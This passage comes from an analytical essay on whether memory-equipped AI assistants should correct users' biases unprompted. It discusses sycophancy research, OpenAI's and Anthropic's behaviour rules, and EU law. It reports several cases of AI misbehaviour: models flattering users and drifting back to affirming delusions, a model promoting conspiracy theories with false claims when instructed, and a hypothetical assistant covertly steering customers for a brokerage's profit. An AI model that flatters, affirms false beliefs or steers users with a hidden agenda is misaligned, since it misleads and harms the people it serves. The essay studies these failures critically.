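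A stored user model appears to make flattery worse. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chats from 38 people and tested how models responded with and without those chats as context. Models generally agreed more when they had information about the user. Condensed profiles of the kind a memory feature keeps produced the largest increases, including 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also agreed more after invented conversations that were not the user's, by 15% for Llama 4 Scout, so a long context can increase agreement even when it reveals nothing about the person.

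Telling a model to be more critical may not help for long. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) had models talk to simulated users with delusional ideas. Luthra interrupted some conversations to tell the models to be honest, or to point out that they had made the user more confident. The models began to push back each time, but returned to affirming the user within a few turns. They criticized the same claims correctly when Luthra presented them outside the conversation, so a lack of knowledge evidently wasn't why they failed to correct the user.

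Luthra suspects that the model was following the pattern of its own earlier replies, but did not test this. Most of the interventions used one small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and simulated users may behave differently from real ones. If the result holds for larger models, a simple remedy may be to have a fresh copy of the model assess a claim without seeing the earlier chats. That would remove the distinguishing feature of a personalized debiasing assistant, which is its access to those chats.

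An assistant with a memory is unlikely to be neutral by accident, as defenders of correction say. But they have shown only that flattery is a common fault, and a developer can reduce it without making the assistant argue. Alnasser and colleagues found that models mostly kept their original claims when simulated users objected, and that GPT-5.2 hardly ever gave in. On the scale Sharma and colleagues used to rate a conversation's effects on a person's grasp of reality, as Anthropic describes it, the best rating goes to an AI that gives accurate information with appropriate humility. Sycophancy rates worse, and confirming delusions rates worst. An assistant can rate well by answering what its user asks, without praise or a lecture.

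In the restaurant case, too, the assistant could write the woman's business case without calling the plan brilliant. The danger of flattery does not settle whether it should also mention the missing costs.

### Users with delusional beliefs

Developers already have their models respond to delusional beliefs whether or not the user asks, which is the closest thing to unsolicited correction in wide use. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to better recognize and support people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), more than 170 mental health experts helped, and the work led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. That figure measures what the model wrote, not how many users recovered, sought help or stopped using ChatGPT.

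In the same month, OpenAI added related guidance to the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. OpenAI (2025) tells models not to encourage delusions or mania, and to acknowledge a person's feelings without endorsing beliefs that have no basis. Anthropic gave Claude similar instructions in 2025. If someone showed signs of losing touch with reality, Claude was to avoid reinforcing their beliefs, share its concerns openly without talking down to them, and perhaps suggest that they speak to a professional or someone they trust.

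Neither company asks its model to win the argument. Participants in the conspiracy experiments had given reasons for a belief and could weigh new evidence, an ability that psychosis can impair. A man who believes his television is sending him messages may need sleep and a doctor more than evidence against the belief.

The usual objections to unsolicited correction are weaker when a user shows signs of delusion. The possible harm is severe, and many people who recover are glad that someone intervened. The assistant also needs no record of the person's habits, because the signs are in the messages. None of this applies to a woman who is merely too hopeful about a restaurant. A developer who cites delusions to justify correcting everyone's optimism would be treating ordinary misjudgement as an illness.

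Even in this clear case, a model that passes a test with a single alarming message may still drift into agreeing with the user over a month of chats, as models did over a few turns in Luthra's simulations.

### What developers' rules permit

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations that their instructions do not cover. In the new Spec, OpenAI also warns that a model replaces the person's judgement with its own when it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

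OpenAI's solution is for the model to consider how the user might respond if they saw consequences they had overlooked or had a chance to think again. For example, the model may tell someone about to send an angry email that they might regret it later. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide "as a decision the user has already made".

Under the new Spec's rules about flattery, models should approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that a model should not infer such a request from what it thinks the person wants to hear. The woman's assistant therefore could not give her only good news just because she had been asking for good news for two years.

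Other rules concern memory. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the new version, describes several that apply to a debiasing assistant:

- The model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available", and should weigh the benefit against risks such as misreading the user or relying on old information.
- It should keep what the user said apart from what it inferred.
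- A preference it has inferred cannot override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank.
- If the user asks how it used her information, it should answer fully and accurately.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith with contributions from others. It has fewer rules and relies more on the model's judgement. Mowshowitz similarly describes OpenAI's document as rules of action and Anthropic's as concerned with character. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to consider a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as what she wants now, "without being paternalistic or dishonest". They write that people recognize flattery and manipulation as corrosive, and find moralizing and paternalism disrespectful.

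Their examples come from programming but fit the restaurant case well. If a user asks Claude to fix one bug and it notices others, it should point them out, because the user probably wants the whole program to work, but it doesn't necessarily have to fix them. If the user asks for a fix Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then do as asked. By analogy, Claude could tell the woman that her business case has no projected costs, but would still write it.

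The two companies have similar rules on hidden steering. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI commits not to let its models be used for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy", and Mowshowitz reports that the new version keeps this commitment. In an earlier summary, OpenAI tells models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". Under the constitution, Claude should not influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and influence it would be uncomfortable disclosing is a sign that something has gone wrong. Deliberately writing a lukewarm business case would break both companies' rules, but both would allow a brief, open, unrequested remark about the costs.

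The rules differ more on how far concern for a user's welfare may go. Concern for a user's "long-term flourishing" gives Claude a reason to bring up her savings even when she has shown no sign of doubt. OpenAI ties its model more closely to what she would conclude herself. The difference may be small in practice, because Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to respect her right to make decisions about her own life. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers and teach little about hard cases. An angry email is an easy case, since most people have regretted sending one. It is much less clear what someone would conclude on reflection about backing a friend.

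Published rules are also poor evidence of what models do. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. When Costello and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to promote conspiracy theories, it did so in nearly every conversation, and about two in five of its supporting claims were false.

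### Who decides what counts as a bias

In an account of its approach to the Spec, OpenAI says it does not train models to obey only the instructions the company thinks are good for society, because doing so would put it "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But a company that trains an assistant to correct biases also has to adjudicate, because it must choose a standard, such as expected financial return, and decide which departures from it deserve a comment.

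Both companies also let businesses build products on their models, and OpenAI ranks a business's instructions above the user's. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to follow a business's unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, but to give less benefit of the doubt when the potential harm is greater. They note that users may not be able to see these instructions.

Suppose a brokerage that earns a commission on every trade gives its customers a debiasing assistant. It instructs the assistant to watch for customers who hold on to losing shares, a well-documented bias, and to encourage them to sell. Each correction might be true and even helpful. But the brokerage has no reason to ask the assistant to correct overconfidence, which makes people trade too much. Customers would see sound arguments and never learn that the brokerage had chosen which of their biases to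 correct.

A business could have its assistant correct only the user biases that cost the business money. A rule requiring accuracy would not prevent this, because the problem is which true things the assistant brings up. Anthropic gives users some protections that no business can override, which helps against open abuse, but it is less clear that they would cover this kind of selective correction.

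Several other authorities could set the standard, but each has a drawback. Psychologists know the research best, but as Rizzo and Whitman's critique shows, experts disagree about which departures from a model of rational choice are mistakes. A government that published an official list of biases would be tempted to include distrust of the government. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, urge Anthropic to anchor its undefined ethical terms in human rights law, which protects freedom of thought and opinion and would give outsiders a public text to hold the company to. A developer could learn from that law not to punish or conceal a belief, but not whether a belief about a restaurant is biased. Lawfare describes Claude's constitution as framed like a legal charter. Charters usually draw their authority from some form of consent by the people they govern, but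 Claude's users never voted on the constitution.

The user is the best authority on her own goals, such as whether the restaurant is an investment or a favour. But she cannot decide facts like what the restaurant's costs will be or whether measles vaccines cause autism. On factual questions, the assistant has less need for an appointed authority, because it can show her the evidence and its source and let her check them.

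To exercise this authority, she would need to see what the assistant has recorded, which chats it drew on, what standard it is applying, and whether a business other than the developer chose that standard. A notice that it "may personalize responses" would not be enough. She would also need to be able to delete an entry or switch off correction without losing the assistant's other features. OpenAI's rule that models should explain how they used context partly meets these needs, but only when she thinks to ask.

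### What European law requires

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique meets three conditions. It must materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. And it must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

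An assistant that openly lists the costs missing from a business plan improves its user's ability to make an informed decision, so the ban does not apply. The lukewarm case is deceptive and might well change her decision, but if her savings stay in the bank as a result, significant harm would be hard to show. The Act therefore probably leaves some well-meant deception legal, although nearly every philosopher in this debate would reject it. If an assistant used her optimism to sell her a stake in a failing restaurant, the harm would be clear and the ban could apply.

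The Act also bans systems that distort behaviour in harmful ways by exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. A habit of ignoring contrary evidence is not one of these. Severe mental illness could count as a disability, so someone in Allan Brooks's position might have more protection than the woman does.

The AI Act separately bans sorting individuals by their biometric data, such as images of their faces, to deduce their political opinions or religious beliefs. This ban does not cover a user model built from typed messages, because such a model does not use biometric data.

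The EU's general data protection law prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or health, unless an exception applies. The most relevant exception for an assistant is the person's explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that the prohibition can cover data that reveal such facts only indirectly. It would not normally cover an entry in an assistant's record such as "holds losing shares too long". It would cover "believes that Jews control the government" and might cover "distrusts vaccines", depending on what else the record shows.

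The beliefs that many defenders of correction most want an assistant to challenge, because they harm other people, are often the ones for which the law requires the clearest permission before a company keeps a record. An assistant could still answer a father's false claim about vaccines when he makes it, since replying does not require storing a profile of his beliefs. The debunking conversations did not require such a profile either.

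The same law gives people the right to see the data a company holds about them, including its inferences, and to have mistakes corrected. It also requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. If an assistant uses sensitive data to challenge a user, a pact that makes her wait a day to switch off the challenges would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. The company could keep the delay for arguments about her spending, but it would have to stop using its record of her politics as soon as she withdrew consent.
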